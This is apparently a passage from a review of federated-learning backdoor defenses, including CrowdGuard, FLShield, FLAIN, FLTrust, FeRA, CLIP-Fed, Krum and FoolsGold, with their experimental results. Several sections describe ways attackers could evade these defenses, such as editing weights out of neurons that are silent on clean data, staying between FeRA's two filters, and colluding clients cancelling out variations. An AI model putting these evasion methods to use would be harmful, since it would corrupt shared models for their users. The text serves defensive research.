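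The next step reduces each model's values to one number, its position along the direction in which the models differ most. Models from honest clients should scatter about evenly on both sides of the median. If statistical tests find a significant imbalance or an outlier, the enclave splits the models into two groups, marks the smaller group as poisoned, and repeats the tests on the rest. Finally, the server groups the clients' votes, discards the smaller group, and follows the most common vote in the larger one. Rejecting the smaller group in both steps assumes that most clients are honest. A malicious client can still corrupt its vote by feeding the enclave false data.

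In the main experiment, 9 of 20 clients tried to plant a semantic backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. CrowdGuard reduced the ASR from 80% to 0%, and main-task accuracy was 61.5% without it and 62.0% with it. Rieger and colleagues then varied the share of attackers, the amount of poisoned data, the kind of backdoor and the distribution of client data. In nearly all of these runs, CrowdGuard correctly classified every model as poisoned or honest, even when each of ten clients had images from a different class.

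The one exception was the first round of training from random weights. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the results table implies that it rejected them all. Either way, the global model did not learn the backdoor.

These are the strongest detection results of any method in this section, but the main comparison covers only one round. Every ASR in it is 0%, 80% or 100%, which suggests that the test used only a few triggered images. This affects the detection rates less, because they come from counting models. The system also needs suitable hardware on every validating client, and Rieger and colleagues designed it mainly for a small number of institutions, such as hospitals. Checking 20 models took about 30 seconds in an enclave.

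### FLShield: clients measure loss on blended models

*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) protects privacy without enclaves by having the server blend similar updates before validators see them, so no validator sees another client's model on its own. One version sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster. The other makes one blend per client, with 25% from that client's update and 75% from updates that point in similar directions. In tests, the validators could not reconstruct recognizable training images from the blends.

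Each validator measures how much a blended model lowers the loss on its own examples of each class:

impact(c) = average over examples of class c of [loss of old global model − loss of blended model]

Validators leave a class blank when they have too few examples of it. The server fills the gaps with estimates, discards reports that look very different from the others, and averages the rest. It then scores each blend by its worst class, because averaging over ten classes could hide an attack on one. The server keeps the top half of the blends and averages the original client updates that went into them, after scaling down any that are too large.

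There is no threshold that a model has to meet. FLShield rejects half of the blends in every round, so when nobody attacks it still discards about half of the honest updates in the version with one blend per client. With 40% of clients malicious, Kabir and colleagues measured the following ASRs:

| Backdoor | FedAvg | All malicious updates removed | FLShield, clusters | FLShield, one blend per client |
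|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split pattern, Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Split pattern, CIFAR-10 | 66.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| Semantic, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both versions worked almost as well as removing every malicious update. In the split-pattern tests, main-task accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of FedAvg's. The edge-case result is useful because validators' data is unlikely to include rare inputs, yet FLShield still removed almost all of the effect that removing malicious updates could prevent. FLShield did less well on loan records, where the split pattern made the version with one blend per client less effective.

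Blending helps detection as well as privacy. The defense failed when validators tested individual updates directly, apparently because a model trained on one client's data performs poorly on other clients' data even when that client is honest. However, the server cannot safely build the new model from the blends. In one test, malicious updates made up 8.6% of the accepted blends, but averaging the blends produced an ASR of 51%, compared with 0.4% when the server went back to the original updates.

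### How dependable the side effects are

Kabir and colleagues found that per-class accuracy did not work as well as per-class loss. Against a split-pattern backdoor, loss distinguished malicious blends from honest ones, but accuracy did not. In a label-flipping attack on CIFAR-10, the final model recognized 25% of images in the attacked class when validators used accuracy, and 89% when they used loss.

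This is because accuracy changes only when the model's top prediction changes. If the probability it gives to the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the prediction is still correct, but the loss, −ln(p), rises from about 0.11 to 0.51. This suggests a weakness in BaFFLe, which counts wrong predictions, but the evidence is indirect because BaFFLe compares successive global models, not blends from a single round.

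Loss can reveal a malicious update because the attacker uses part of each training batch for triggered examples and so learns less from clean ones. When each batch contained very few triggered examples, however, malicious blends did reach the accepted half. Kabir and colleagues respond that such an attack does not work anyway, since the ASR was only 3.3% with four triggered examples per batch, even under FedAvg. This is a good answer for the split pattern they tested, but it is less convincing for optimized triggers such as IBA's, which can partly work before any client has sent a poisoned update.

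The attacks designed against FLShield falsify the validators' reports, and FLShield kept the ASR below 3% against them. But they do not train the malicious update to score well on each class, as an attacker facing a loss test would want to do. The adaptive attacks on CrowdGuard were better in this respect, since they changed the attacker's training loss to keep the model's weights or hidden outputs close to normal. CrowdGuard detected both kinds of attack.

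Rieger and colleagues explain this success by arguing that an attacker cannot hide a backdoor in every layer without weakening it. That may be true of the attacks they ran, but not in general. If a neuron outputs zero on all clean images and becomes active when the trigger appears, an attacker can train honestly and then change only the weights that lead out of this neuron. On clean images those weights are multiplied by zero, so the output of every later layer stays the same. CrowdGuard therefore couldn't distinguish this model from an honest one, whatever clean data its clients had. The attacker would first have to find such a neuron and a trigger that activates it, and it is unclear how often this is possible.

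### Pruning and flipping inactive neurons

A different kind of defense repairs the model after training. A 2020 method by Wu and colleagues prunes (removes) the neurons that are least active on clean data, on the theory that some of them respond only to the trigger. Each client runs the model on its own data and ranks the neurons by activity. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the server combines the rankings into one list and uses accuracy on a validation set to decide how far down the list to prune. They report that when at most 10% of clients were malicious, split patterns had a remaining ASR of 13% and main-task accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

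*FLAIN* keeps the idea of inactive neurons but reverses what they learned. The server needs a small clean dataset with equal numbers from each class. The experiments used 60 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the simpler datasets. The method works on one layer near the end of the network:

1. The server saves the layer's weights before training starts. When training ends, it calculates how much each weight has changed.
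2. It runs the clean images through the model and records the average activity of each neuron that feeds into the layer.
3. For neurons below an activity threshold, it reverses the change. If a weight started at w₀ and changed by Δw, it becomes w₀ − Δw instead of w₀ + Δw.
4. It raises the threshold a little and repeats step 3, until accuracy on the clean images has fallen by a set amount (at most 3.5 percentage points). It then rescales the layer to its original overall size.

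Flipping is more aggressive than pruning. Suppose backdoor training raised a weight from 0.1 to 0.9. Pruning sets it to 0, so the neuron no longer affects the next layer through that weight. Flipping sets it to −0.7, so when the trigger activates the neuron, it pushes the next layer in the opposite direction.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with ten clients, 40% of them malicious. The attack made the model label planes with a pattern on them as another class. Each cell gives the ASR, then main-task accuracy.

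| Planes labelled as | Client data | No defense | Pruning | FLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | IID | 97.3%, 85.6% | 84.1%, 85.0% | 0.1%, 85.1% |
| Frogs | IID | 97.4%, 84.3% | 14.5%, 82.9% | 0%, 83.2% |
| Horses | IID | 97.1%, 85.4% | 65.3%, 81.2% | 0.3%, 82.8% |
| Dogs | Dirichlet α = 0.5 | 91.9%, 77.7% | 79.2%, 73.2% | 1.9%, 75.1% |

The pruning column reports results for a simplified version that uses the server's images and a single layer, so it is weak evidence about the full method by Wu and colleagues. The results do show how much the outcome can depend on the attacker's choice of label. On handwritten characters with IID clients, the same pruning lowered the ASR to 0.3% or less.

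A repair of this kind does not have to distinguish honest clients from malicious ones, and FLAIN still worked when half of the clients were malicious. It reduced accuracy more when malicious clients poisoned less of their data. When they poisoned 60% of it, FLAIN lowered the ASR from 97.0% to 1.0% and accuracy by 0.9 points. When they poisoned 20%, it lowered the ASR from 92.6% to 3.1% and accuracy by five points.

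Both methods depend on the backdoor using neurons that clean data barely activate. Artificial patterns fit this condition well, and the experiments in *FLAIN* used only fixed and split patterns. A semantic backdoor may not fit it. If the trigger is a green car, the neurons that respond to green things and to cars are also active on ordinary photographs. The server starts with the least active neurons, so accuracy would probably fall and make it stop before it reached these. According to *FLAIN*, Wu and colleagues also noticed that pruning damages both the backdoor and the main task when the two share neurons. An attacker who knows about the repair could deliberately train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary images activate.

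### Unlearning a known attacker

If the server knows which client planted the backdoor, it can try to remove that client's contribution. A 2022 method, also by a group led by Wu, subtracts the sum of all the client's updates from the global model. This damages the model, because later updates from honest clients built on the ones removed. The server repairs it by knowledge distillation, which means training it to reproduce the outputs of another model, in this case the old global model, on unlabelled clean examples. The old model still contains the backdoor, but clean examples don't trigger it, so the damaged model is trained only on the old model's ordinary behaviour.

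Clean data contains no trigger, which helps the defender in this step. Nguyen and colleagues report that the method lowered the attack success rate to 0% and kept main-task accuracy within one percentage point of its earlier value. They tested it with IID data, a single artificial trigger and one malicious client out of ten. They point out that nobody had shown whether it works on semantic backdoors. It may not, because if the unlabelled examples include the natural trigger, the old model will give them the attacker's label and teach the backdoor again.

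The server also has to identify the attacker before unlearning. BaFFLe cannot do this because it only detects that something is wrong with a whole round. CrowdGuard can, but if it catches the malicious update in time, there is nothing to unlearn. Unlearning is most useful when someone discovers the attacker later, but it requires the server to have kept every update that client sent. The server cannot do this under secure aggregation because it never receives individual updates.

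## Where clean data would come from and what it costs

FLTrust and FLAIN both need clean examples on the server, and experimenters get these by setting aside part of a public dataset. In the main FLTrust experiments, Cao and colleagues took them from the clients' data, which a real server never sees. A real provider would have to find clean data elsewhere, and it might match the clients' data much less closely.

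### Five possible sources

Cao and colleagues suggest that the provider hire people to label data, or ask its own employees to produce and label it. They argue that this is often affordable because FLTrust needs only about 100 examples, but the cost depends more on the kind of data than on the number of examples. Their argument is plausible for handwritten digits, which anyone can write and label. It is less plausible for the tissue images in CH-MNIST, one of their test datasets, because the provider would need images from patients, permission to use them and somebody qualified to label them.

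A provider could also get clean data from users who agree to share theirs, from public datasets, or from a single client that everyone trusts. The answers in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Source | Clean? | Representative? | Current? | Lawful to hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid labelling | If the workers are careful and honest | Depends on where the unlabelled inputs come from | On the day of purchase | Depends on the inputs |
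| Employees | Unless one of them is an attacker | Only of people like the employees | Easy to refresh | Probably, with consent |
| Opt-in users | Not guaranteed, since an attacker can volunteer | Only of people who volunteer | Yes | Within the terms of the consent |
| Public data | Not guaranteed, since anyone may have altered it | Often not | Gets older | Depends on the licence and the people in the data |
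| One trusted client | If the trust is justified | Only of that client | Yes | The client can keep the data and do the scoring itself |

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned, which could happen if the data come from the internet or an insider tampers with them. A poisoned root dataset could do more damage than a malicious client. If it contains the trigger with the attacker's label, the server's own update will point partly towards the backdoor, and FLTrust will give more weight to clients whose updates point the same way. Cao and colleagues recommend having employees make the data, but this doesn't remove the risk from insiders. They also suggest future work on a root dataset divided into subsets with different levels of trust. A provider could then combine a small set made by its staff with a larger public one.

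Cao and colleagues' main example of employees doing this is Google, which they say has its staff type with Gboard, its phone keyboard, to create the root dataset for next-word prediction. They cite a Google blog post from April 2017, more than three years before FLTrust, so it can't be evidence that Google used the data to score client updates the way FLTrust does. The example makes the idea look practical, but it doesn't show that the defense works.

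A server that uses one trusted client's data doesn't have to collect any, but that data may be badly skewed. If FLTrust's root dataset came from one client in the experiments that grouped clients by label, half of its examples would belong to a single class at q = 0.5. The adaptive attack began to break FLTrust on CIFAR-10 at about that level of bias. At q = 0.9, nine-tenths would belong to one class, and the model would probably fail even without an attack.

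Clean data also go out of date. FLTrust uses the same root dataset in every round. This caused no trouble in the original experiments, which ran for 1,000 to 2,500 rounds, because the clients' data never changed either. In real use, a keyboard model has to learn new names and slang, and an intrusion detector has to learn new kinds of attack. The first honest clients to encounter these would send updates less similar to the server's, and FLTrust would give those updates less weight. To prevent this, the provider has to keep paying for new data.

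Cao and colleagues name three real uses of federated learning: Gboard, credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank, and MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project with more than ten pharmaceutical companies. They do not report that any of these projects used FLTrust or a similar defense. The three would face different problems in getting trusted data. Google has thousands of employees who could type text for Gboard, but it is hard to see which of the rival drug companies would supply the data for MELLODDY.

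### What a small sample leaves out

If a group makes up a share p of the data, the chance that n random examples include none from that group is (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that a test set contains no examples of a natural trigger.

| Group's share of the data | Chance that 100 examples include none | Examples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
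| 1% | 37% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 3,000 |

The first row helps explain why 100 examples looked like enough. Cao and colleagues varied the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on handwritten digits and found only slight improvements above 100. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the data, so a random sample of 100 almost certainly includes all ten. On a task with 100 equally common classes, a sample of the same size would miss about 37 of them.

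One example may not help much either, since it would be only 1% of a 100-example root dataset and would have little effect on the server's update. The server would need about 1,600 examples in total for a 95% chance of having at least ten from a group that makes up 1% of the data. If a group is missing, FLTrust may give little or no weight to honest clients with data from that group, and the model may then work badly for them.

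The formula assumes random sampling, and neither employees nor volunteers are a random sample of users. If nobody on the staff writes in a particular language, neither 100 nor 10,000 examples from them will include it.

There is also a limit to how much clean data a defense can reasonably require, because a server with enough good data could train the model without any clients. With 100 examples, a server training alone did much worse than FLTrust, but the gap should shrink as the root dataset grows. In the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the server's network was already accurate before federated training began, so the clients had little to add.

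FLTrust is most useful when the server has enough data to recognize a good update but too little to train a good model. There may be no such amount of data if the main reason for federated learning is to learn from rare cases. For example, hospitals might cooperate because each sees only a few patients with a rare disease. If the server's root dataset represented those patients well, it would already contain much of the information the hospitals hoped to gain from one another.

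### The privacy objection

Dao and colleagues object to FLTrust for a different reason. They write that clean data on the server "contradicts FL's core privacy guarantees", so the server in their benchmark has none. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that defenses like FLTrust require centralized access to client data.

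Cao and colleagues describe FLTrust's provider as collecting the root dataset independently, so clients hand over no extra data. If ten employees each write ten digits, for example, no client loses any privacy. The privacy objection is stronger if the provider takes examples from users, although users can agree to that.

FLTrust does put clients' privacy at risk, but through the server's access to individual updates rather than through the dataset. The server has to read these updates, which can leak private data and which secure aggregation would hide. The server in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues reads them too, so they accept what is probably the larger risk to clients while rejecting a dataset that need not contain any client's data.

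Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) make the more modest and more convincing point in *Defending the Edge* that the clean data defenses need to repair the global model may be unavailable where privacy matters. This is a practical problem even if holding the data would harm nobody.

Privacy and representativeness conflict in the choice of clean data. The data that best represent the clients are the clients' own, which the server is not supposed to have, and data that a provider can freely collect may look quite different. The main FLTrust experiments show that the method can work with a representative root dataset, but the answer to the privacy objection relies on data from a source other than the clients. A convincing test would use a root dataset that people outside the federation had actually collected.

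### Testing client models on unrelated images

Another option is to use clean data that doesn't have to match the clients' data. BackdoorIndicator, a 2024 method by Li and Dai, detects backdoors using data from outside the model's usual task, which researchers call out-of-distribution data. FeRA (Federated Representative-Attention), a defense proposed by Obioma and colleagues, needs only a few images, which can come from another dataset. It measures how much a client's training has changed the model's internal response to each image. Despite its name, it has no trained attention mechanism like the ones in language models.

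The server keeps 64 images. Each round, it runs them through the global model and every client's model, and records the outputs of the layer just before the final classification. For each client i, it then subtracts the global model's outputs from the client's to get a table of changes, Rᵢ, with one row per image.

Honest clients with varied data should change the model's response to different images in different ways. A client planting a backdoor trains the model to give triggered images the same label, and Obioma and colleagues found that its changes varied less from image to image. In their measurements, the five largest components of this variation were on average 68% smaller for malicious clients than for honest ones.

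FeRA turns this observation into two filters:

1. The consistency filter looks for three signs at once. The client must be in the lower half of the round for the amount of change in Rᵢ, and in the lower half for cosine similarity between its weights and the global model's. It must also be in roughly the top 40% for similarity to its closest match among the other clients, which may suggest that several attackers are training the same backdoor.
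2. The norm-inflation filter looks for the opposite problem, an unusually large change. It compares the largest component of variation in Rᵢ with the median for the round, and flags a client that is more than six median absolute deviations above it. (The median absolute deviation is the typical distance from the median.)

In FeRA, the server multiplies a flagged client's update by 0.1 and then averages as usual, so an honest client flagged by mistake still contributes a little.

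None of these calculations uses the images' labels, so a provider would not have to pay anyone to label them. The images also don't have to cover every class. On Tiny-ImageNet, 64 images can cover at most 64 of the 200 classes, yet FeRA reduced the ASR from 88% to 0.1%.

The most relevant test changed where the images came from. Clients trained on CIFAR-10 with Dirichlet α = 0.5, and the attack was Neurotoxin, which makes a backdoor last longer by placing it in weights that honest clients' training changes slowly. Without a defense, Neurotoxin's attack success rate (ASR) was above 90%.

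| Images on the server | ASR with CIFAR-10 images | ASR with CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 64 | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 128 | 1.2% | 2.6% |

With 64 images, switching to CIFAR-100 also lowered main-task accuracy from 87.3% to 84.5%, a small drop in exchange for not needing matching data. The mismatch is milder than Obioma and colleagues suggest when they call it severe. CIFAR-100 has different classes, but its images are also 32×32-pixel colour photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. A hospital that used holiday photographs to test a model for X-rays would face a much larger mismatch, and this experiment is not evidence that FeRA could handle it.

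Instead of representative data, FeRA relies on an assumption about how backdoor training changes a model. That assumption holds less well when clients differ a lot. At α = 0.1, the average attack success rate (ASR) over eight attacks was 7.6%, compared with 1.7% at α = 0.5, and one attack reached 18.7%. The choice of layer matters even more. When the server combined the outputs of an early, a middle and a late layer, the defense had almost no effect on Neurotoxin, which reached an ASR of 93%. Obioma and colleagues also report worse results, with ASRs of 4% to 15%, on the small networks often used for handwritten digits.

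FeRA also assumes that attackers are a minority in each round, since a majority could shift the medians. In the experiments, attackers made up at most 40% of the participants in any round.

An attacker who knows the rules may have an easier task than Obioma and colleagues suggest. The consistency filter flags a client only if it shows all three signs, so an attacker can get past it by avoiding any one of them. Obioma and colleagues argue instead that full evasion would require looking normal on several measures at once. The Anticipate attack got past the consistency filter by adding variation, and its ASR was 96% when this was the only filter. Adding the norm-inflation filter caught the attack and lowered the ASR to 1.8%. An attacker could still aim for the range between the two filters by showing more variation than the median client but too little to count as an outlier, as many honest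 clients do.

Their own adaptive attack limited the size of its updates, partly aligned them with honest ones and gradually increased the poisoning. Its attack success rate was 11% on CIFAR-10 and below 0.5% on four other datasets. This is encouraging, but the attack did not directly search for updates that neither filter would catch.

Obioma and colleagues also simulated a small federation like one that hospitals or banks might set up, with ten clients that all took part in every round. On non-IID data, the ASR was 1.9% with FeRA and 18% with FLTrust. The clients still trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, so the experiment tests the size of such a federation but not the kind of data a hospital or bank would have.

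### Getting clean knowledge from a pretrained model

CLIP-Fed, a defense by Gai and colleagues, corrects the global model using CLIP, a model trained on large numbers of captioned images. CLIP places images and text in the same feature space, so it can often recognize a frog without further training by comparing the picture with the word "frog". The defense still needs images on the server, but a generative model produces them.

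Before training starts, the server uses a multimodal language model to generate pictures of each class in varied settings, such as a small airplane under a cloudy sky. It then alters the pictures to imitate the effect of a trigger. To find out what to alter, it adds a visible trigger to a clean image and splits both versions into frequency bands, from broad shapes to fine detail. It adds random noise to the band that the trigger changed most in the generated pictures and keeps their correct labels.

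Each round then has three steps:

1. The server groups similar client models and discards those outside the main group, which must contain at least half of the clients. It averages the rest.
2. It retrains the part of the global model that extracts features. The features of a generated frog should move closer to CLIP's features for frogs, both from images and from text, and away from those of other classes.
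3. It trains the whole global model to give the correct labels and to match CLIP's output probabilities. This is knowledge distillation, with CLIP as the teacher.

The trigger matters less here than in the tests of clean accuracy. CLIP has not learned the clients' backdoor, so retraining on its features can weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label even if the server does not have the trigger. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and non-IID data. FLAME, the closest competing method, also discards models outside the main group, then limits the size of the remaining updates and adds noise.

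| Defense | Fixed patch, ASR | Fixed patch, accuracy | Split pattern, ASR | Split pattern, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 96.1% | 78.9% | 91.7% | 78.2% |
| FLTrust | 84.8% | 73.5% | 46.7% | 76.2% |
| FLAME | 3.6% | 70.8% | 4.2% | 72.8% |
| CLIP-Fed | 2.8% | 81.5% | 1.9% | 81.8% |

In this test, CLIP-Fed beat FLAME mostly on accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its ASR against the fixed patch was also much lower, at 0.4% compared with 38% for FLAME. Removing either of the steps that use CLIP raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 2.6% to 6.3% or 7.4%, so both steps contribute. But Gai and colleagues did not test CLIP-Fed without the grouping step or the frequency noise, and FLAME's results suggest that grouping may account for much of the reduction in ASR.

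FLTrust's result is far worse than in *Defending the Edge*, where its ASR against a fixed patch on CIFAR-10 was 8.3%. Obioma and colleagues used IID data for that test, but uneven data may not explain the whole difference, because FLTrust's ASR under Neurotoxin was still only 10% at α = 0.2. Gai and colleagues do not describe the root dataset they gave FLTrust, so a poor one could have contributed. Published comparisons with FLTrust are hard to interpret without a description of the root dataset.

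CLIP-Fed needs no client data on the server, but CLIP and the image generator must be free of backdoors and perform well on the relevant kind of data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show everyday things that appear in many captioned photographs, so the results do not show how well the method would work on tissue images. It could not work on network traffic without a different pretrained model. The grouping step relies on most clients being honest. The added noise is designed for triggers made of blocks of pixels, and all four attacks in the experiments used artificial triggers.

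The upper limit on server data applies here too. If CLIP already recognizes the classes, the provider could train a small model from CLIP and the generated pictures alone. CLIP-Fed was more accurate than FedAvg in most tests on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the model learned a good deal from the server. Gai and colleagues do not report the accuracy of CLIP alone or of a model trained without clients, so it is unclear how much the clients added.

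### Generating data on the clients

*Improving Defenses against Backdoors in Federated Learning using Data Generation*, a master's thesis by van Moergestel (2025), uses generated data for a different purpose. The clients generate the data themselves to make their datasets more alike before federated training starts. Honest updates should then differ less, which could help defenses that discard unusual updates.

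Each client trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on its own data, which never leaves the client. A GAN has a generator, which produces new examples, and a second network, which learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce examples that the second network cannot distinguish from real data. The client then generates extra examples of the classes it has too few of.

Van Moergestel tested this with ten clients, four of them malicious. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with q = 0.9, where one class dominates each client's data.

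| Defense | ASR without generated data | ASR with generated data | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 89.3% | 16.5% | 58.4% |
| Krum | 98.1% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 16.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.0% | 29.3% | 14.4% | 27.8% |
| FLAME | 98.3% | 18.7% | 30.5% | 29.0% |

ASR fell sharply, but these models were barely usable. Krum's model reached 16.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. A model that gets most ordinary images wrong may also fail to give the attacker's label, so a low ASR is weak evidence that the defense works. The generated data helped ordinary training a lot when there was no defense, but most of that gain disappeared under every defense.

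Results on simpler images were better. On Fashion-MNIST at q = 0.9, generated data lowered FLAME's ASR from 91% to 8% and raised its accuracy from 69% to 75%. But generated data could weaken a defense that already worked. Krum's ASR on CIFAR-10 at q = 0.5 rose from 1.4% to 11%.

The method assumes that a client can learn to generate examples of classes for which it has few or none. Van Moergestel acknowledges that this is a problem, and the generated CIFAR-10 images were very poor. Their Inception Score, a common measure of quality and variety, was about 1, the lowest possible value. The method also asks every client, including malicious ones, to run the generator. This may dilute the malicious clients' poisoned examples with clean ones, but a real attacker could skip this step.

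## Defenses that assume how client data are distributed

Van Moergestel's generated data made honest clients more alike, which helped Krum and FLAME because both defenses reject unusual updates. Neither needs clean data on the server, but both need honest clients to send similar updates, which is most likely when the clients have similar data. FoolsGold, by contrast, treats similarity as a sign of attack because it assumes that one attacker's clients share a goal while honest clients have different data. If an operator chooses a defense that doesn't suit the clients' data, the server may remove honest clients and keep the attacker.

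### Krum keeps the most central update

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed Krum for distributed training in which some machines may send anything at all, through a fault or on purpose. Suppose the server receives n updates and expects at most f of them to be malicious. It gives each update a score:

score(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Δⱼ closest to Δᵢ

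In each round, the server uses only the update with the lowest score. Krum leaves distant updates out of each score's sum because two attackers could otherwise collude. One would send an extreme update that pulls the average away from the honest clients' updates, and the other would send that average and get the lowest score.

Take five clients whose updates are single numbers, with f = 1. Each score then uses the two closest updates.

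| Client | Update | Two closest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 1 and 1.5 | 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 |
| Benign | 1 | 1.5 and 0 (or 2) | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 |
| Malicious | 1.5 | 1 and 2 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Benign | 2 | 1.5 and 1 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 |
| Benign, unusual data | 6 | 2 and 1.5 | 16 + 20.25 = 36.25 |

Krum selects the malicious update, 1.5, and ranks the client with unusual data last. The four honest updates average 2.25. A plain average of all five updates would have given 2.1, which is closer to the honest average than Krum's result.

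When each update is a single number, 1.5 is harmless because it lies between honest values. A real update has millions of numbers, so an attacker can keep most of them near the middle of the honest values and hide a backdoor in the rest. Krum then gives the attacker's update all of the weight instead of a fifth, which achieves model replacement without enlarging the update.

A variant called Multi-Krum keeps several updates and averages them. If it dropped only the worst update in the example, it would still exclude the client with unusual data, and the attacker's weight would rise from 20% to 25%.

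Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n. It also requires the honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient g, and the draws must not scatter too widely:

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here d is the number of parameters, σ is the typical deviation in each one, and η is a factor that grows with n and f. With 100 clients and f = 20, η is about 36, so the scatter must be less than 1/36 of the gradient's length. Clients can reduce scatter from random sampling by training on larger batches, but this does not remove scatter caused by differences in their data.

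Blanchard and colleagues list biased distribution of data among machines as one possible cause of the failures that Krum should tolerate. An honest client with unusual data therefore counts as faulty. That fits the experiment with airline photographs, in which Krum never selected the honest clients that had these photographs.

### Auror splits the clients into groups

*AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) proposed an earlier defense that also looks for unusual clients. As *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) describes it, the server identifies the model's most important parameters and groups clients by how they changed each one. It then removes clients in small groups that are far from the rest, assuming that most changes to every important parameter come from honest clients.

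If Auror split the updates 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 6 into two groups, the 6, which comes from the honest client with unusual data, would be alone. If the gap between the groups exceeded the threshold, Auror would remove that client and keep the attacker, as Multi-Krum would.

Shen and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by only 3% when 30% of users were malicious. But an attacker can exploit a fixed number of groups by having some of its clients send random models as decoys. If the server makes only two groups, the decoys may end up in one and all the other models in the other, which leaves the backdoored models grouped with the honest ones.

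### FoolsGold penalizes clients that look alike

Fung and colleagues studied attacks by sybils, multiple false clients run by one attacker. They trained a model on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and added false clients that labelled ones as sevens. One false client made the model misread 36% of ones as sevens, and two raised this to 96%. Only one honest client had any ones, so two false clients could outweigh it even though ten of the twelve clients were honest.

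FoolsGold, their defense, needs no limit on the number of malicious clients. Each round has six steps:

1. The server adds up all the updates it has received from each client so far. Call the total Hᵢ.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, using mainly the parameters in the output layer that matter most for predictions. It records each client's highest similarity, vᵢ.
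3. If vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, it multiplies client i's similarity to client j by vᵢ/vⱼ. This step, called pardoning, protects an honest client that somewhat resembles an attacker, because attackers should resemble one another even more.
4. It gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, then divides all the weights by the largest one. At least one client therefore has a weight of 1.
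5. It pushes the weights towards the extremes with a logarithmic function. At the standard setting, a weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and one above about 0.62 becomes 1.
6. It multiplies each client's current update by its weight and adds the results to the global model.

These steps give the following weights for some small invented vectors:

| Situation | Accumulated updates | Final weights |
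|---|---|---|
| Honest clients differ, two colluders | Honest: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0). Malicious: (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1) | Honest 1, 1. Malicious 0, 0 |
| Honest clients are nearly alike, no attacker | Honest: (10, 0), (10, 1), (10, 5) | Honest 0, 0, 1 |
| Honest clients are nearly alike, one attacker | Honest: the same three. Malicious: (0, 10) | Honest 0, 0, 0. Malicious 1 |
| Honest clients differ, colluders vary their updates | Honest: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0). Malicious: (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, −1) | All 1 |

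FoolsGold works as intended in the first case. In the second, the data are IID and all three clients' updates point in nearly the same direction, so their initial weights are small (0.005, 0.005 and 0.12). Dividing by the largest gives 0.04, 0.04 and 1, and step 5 then removes two of the three honest clients. If all three were equally similar, the division would give each a weight of 1, so small, meaningless differences in similarity determine which clients' updates are used.

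In the third case, a lone attacker is the least similar client, so FoolsGold gives it full weight and ignores everyone else.

Colluding attackers can add opposite variations to the same malicious update. Their updates then look unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0, but the variations cancel when the server sums the updates, leaving the malicious part. In tests by Fung and colleagues on handwritten digits, this attack succeeded when the server compared all parameters. It failed when the server compared only the most important ones, fewer than 10% of the total, because the attackers had hidden their variations in unimportant parameters. When the server compared only about 1%, honest clients also began to look like colluders, and accuracy fell.

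They also tested colluders who calculate their own similarity and send poisoned updates only when it is below a set limit. With a very strict limit, the attacker needed at least ten malicious clients for every honest client opposing the attack. This makes the attack harder, but perhaps not for someone who can easily create accounts.

In Fung and colleagues' own test, FoolsGold kept the attack rate below 1% even when honest clients had IID data. This does not necessarily contradict the second and third cases. The test used five colluders with the same mislabelled data, who stayed more alike than the honest clients, so it did not cover a lone attacker. The main experiments also left out the accumulated totals and compared updates from single batches, where random sampling makes honest clients' updates differ. Totals should average out much of that randomness, making honest clients with IID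 data look more alike. That similarity could reduce their weights, since the paper's convergence analysis guarantees honest clients full weight only if no two of them have a similarity above about 0.38 (at the standard setting).

Fung and colleagues acknowledge that FoolsGold cannot handle a lone attacker. In one backdoor test, a single malicious client tried to make the model label images with a white pixel as sevens. The attack failed, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model became poor at recognizing sevens. FoolsGold had apparently penalized the honest client that held the sevens, because its updates also pushed the model towards that label. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum with f = 1, which stopped both a lone attacker and a group of five in their test. But Multi-Krum works poorly when honest clients differ a lot, which is when FoolsGold works best.

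FoolsGold's main advantage is that it does not need an honest majority. It stopped 990 colluders in a system with only ten honest clients.

### FLAME filters, clips and adds noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) designed *FLAME* to make no assumptions about the attack or the clients' data. They accept that a filter will miss some malicious updates, so FLAME tries to weaken those that get through.

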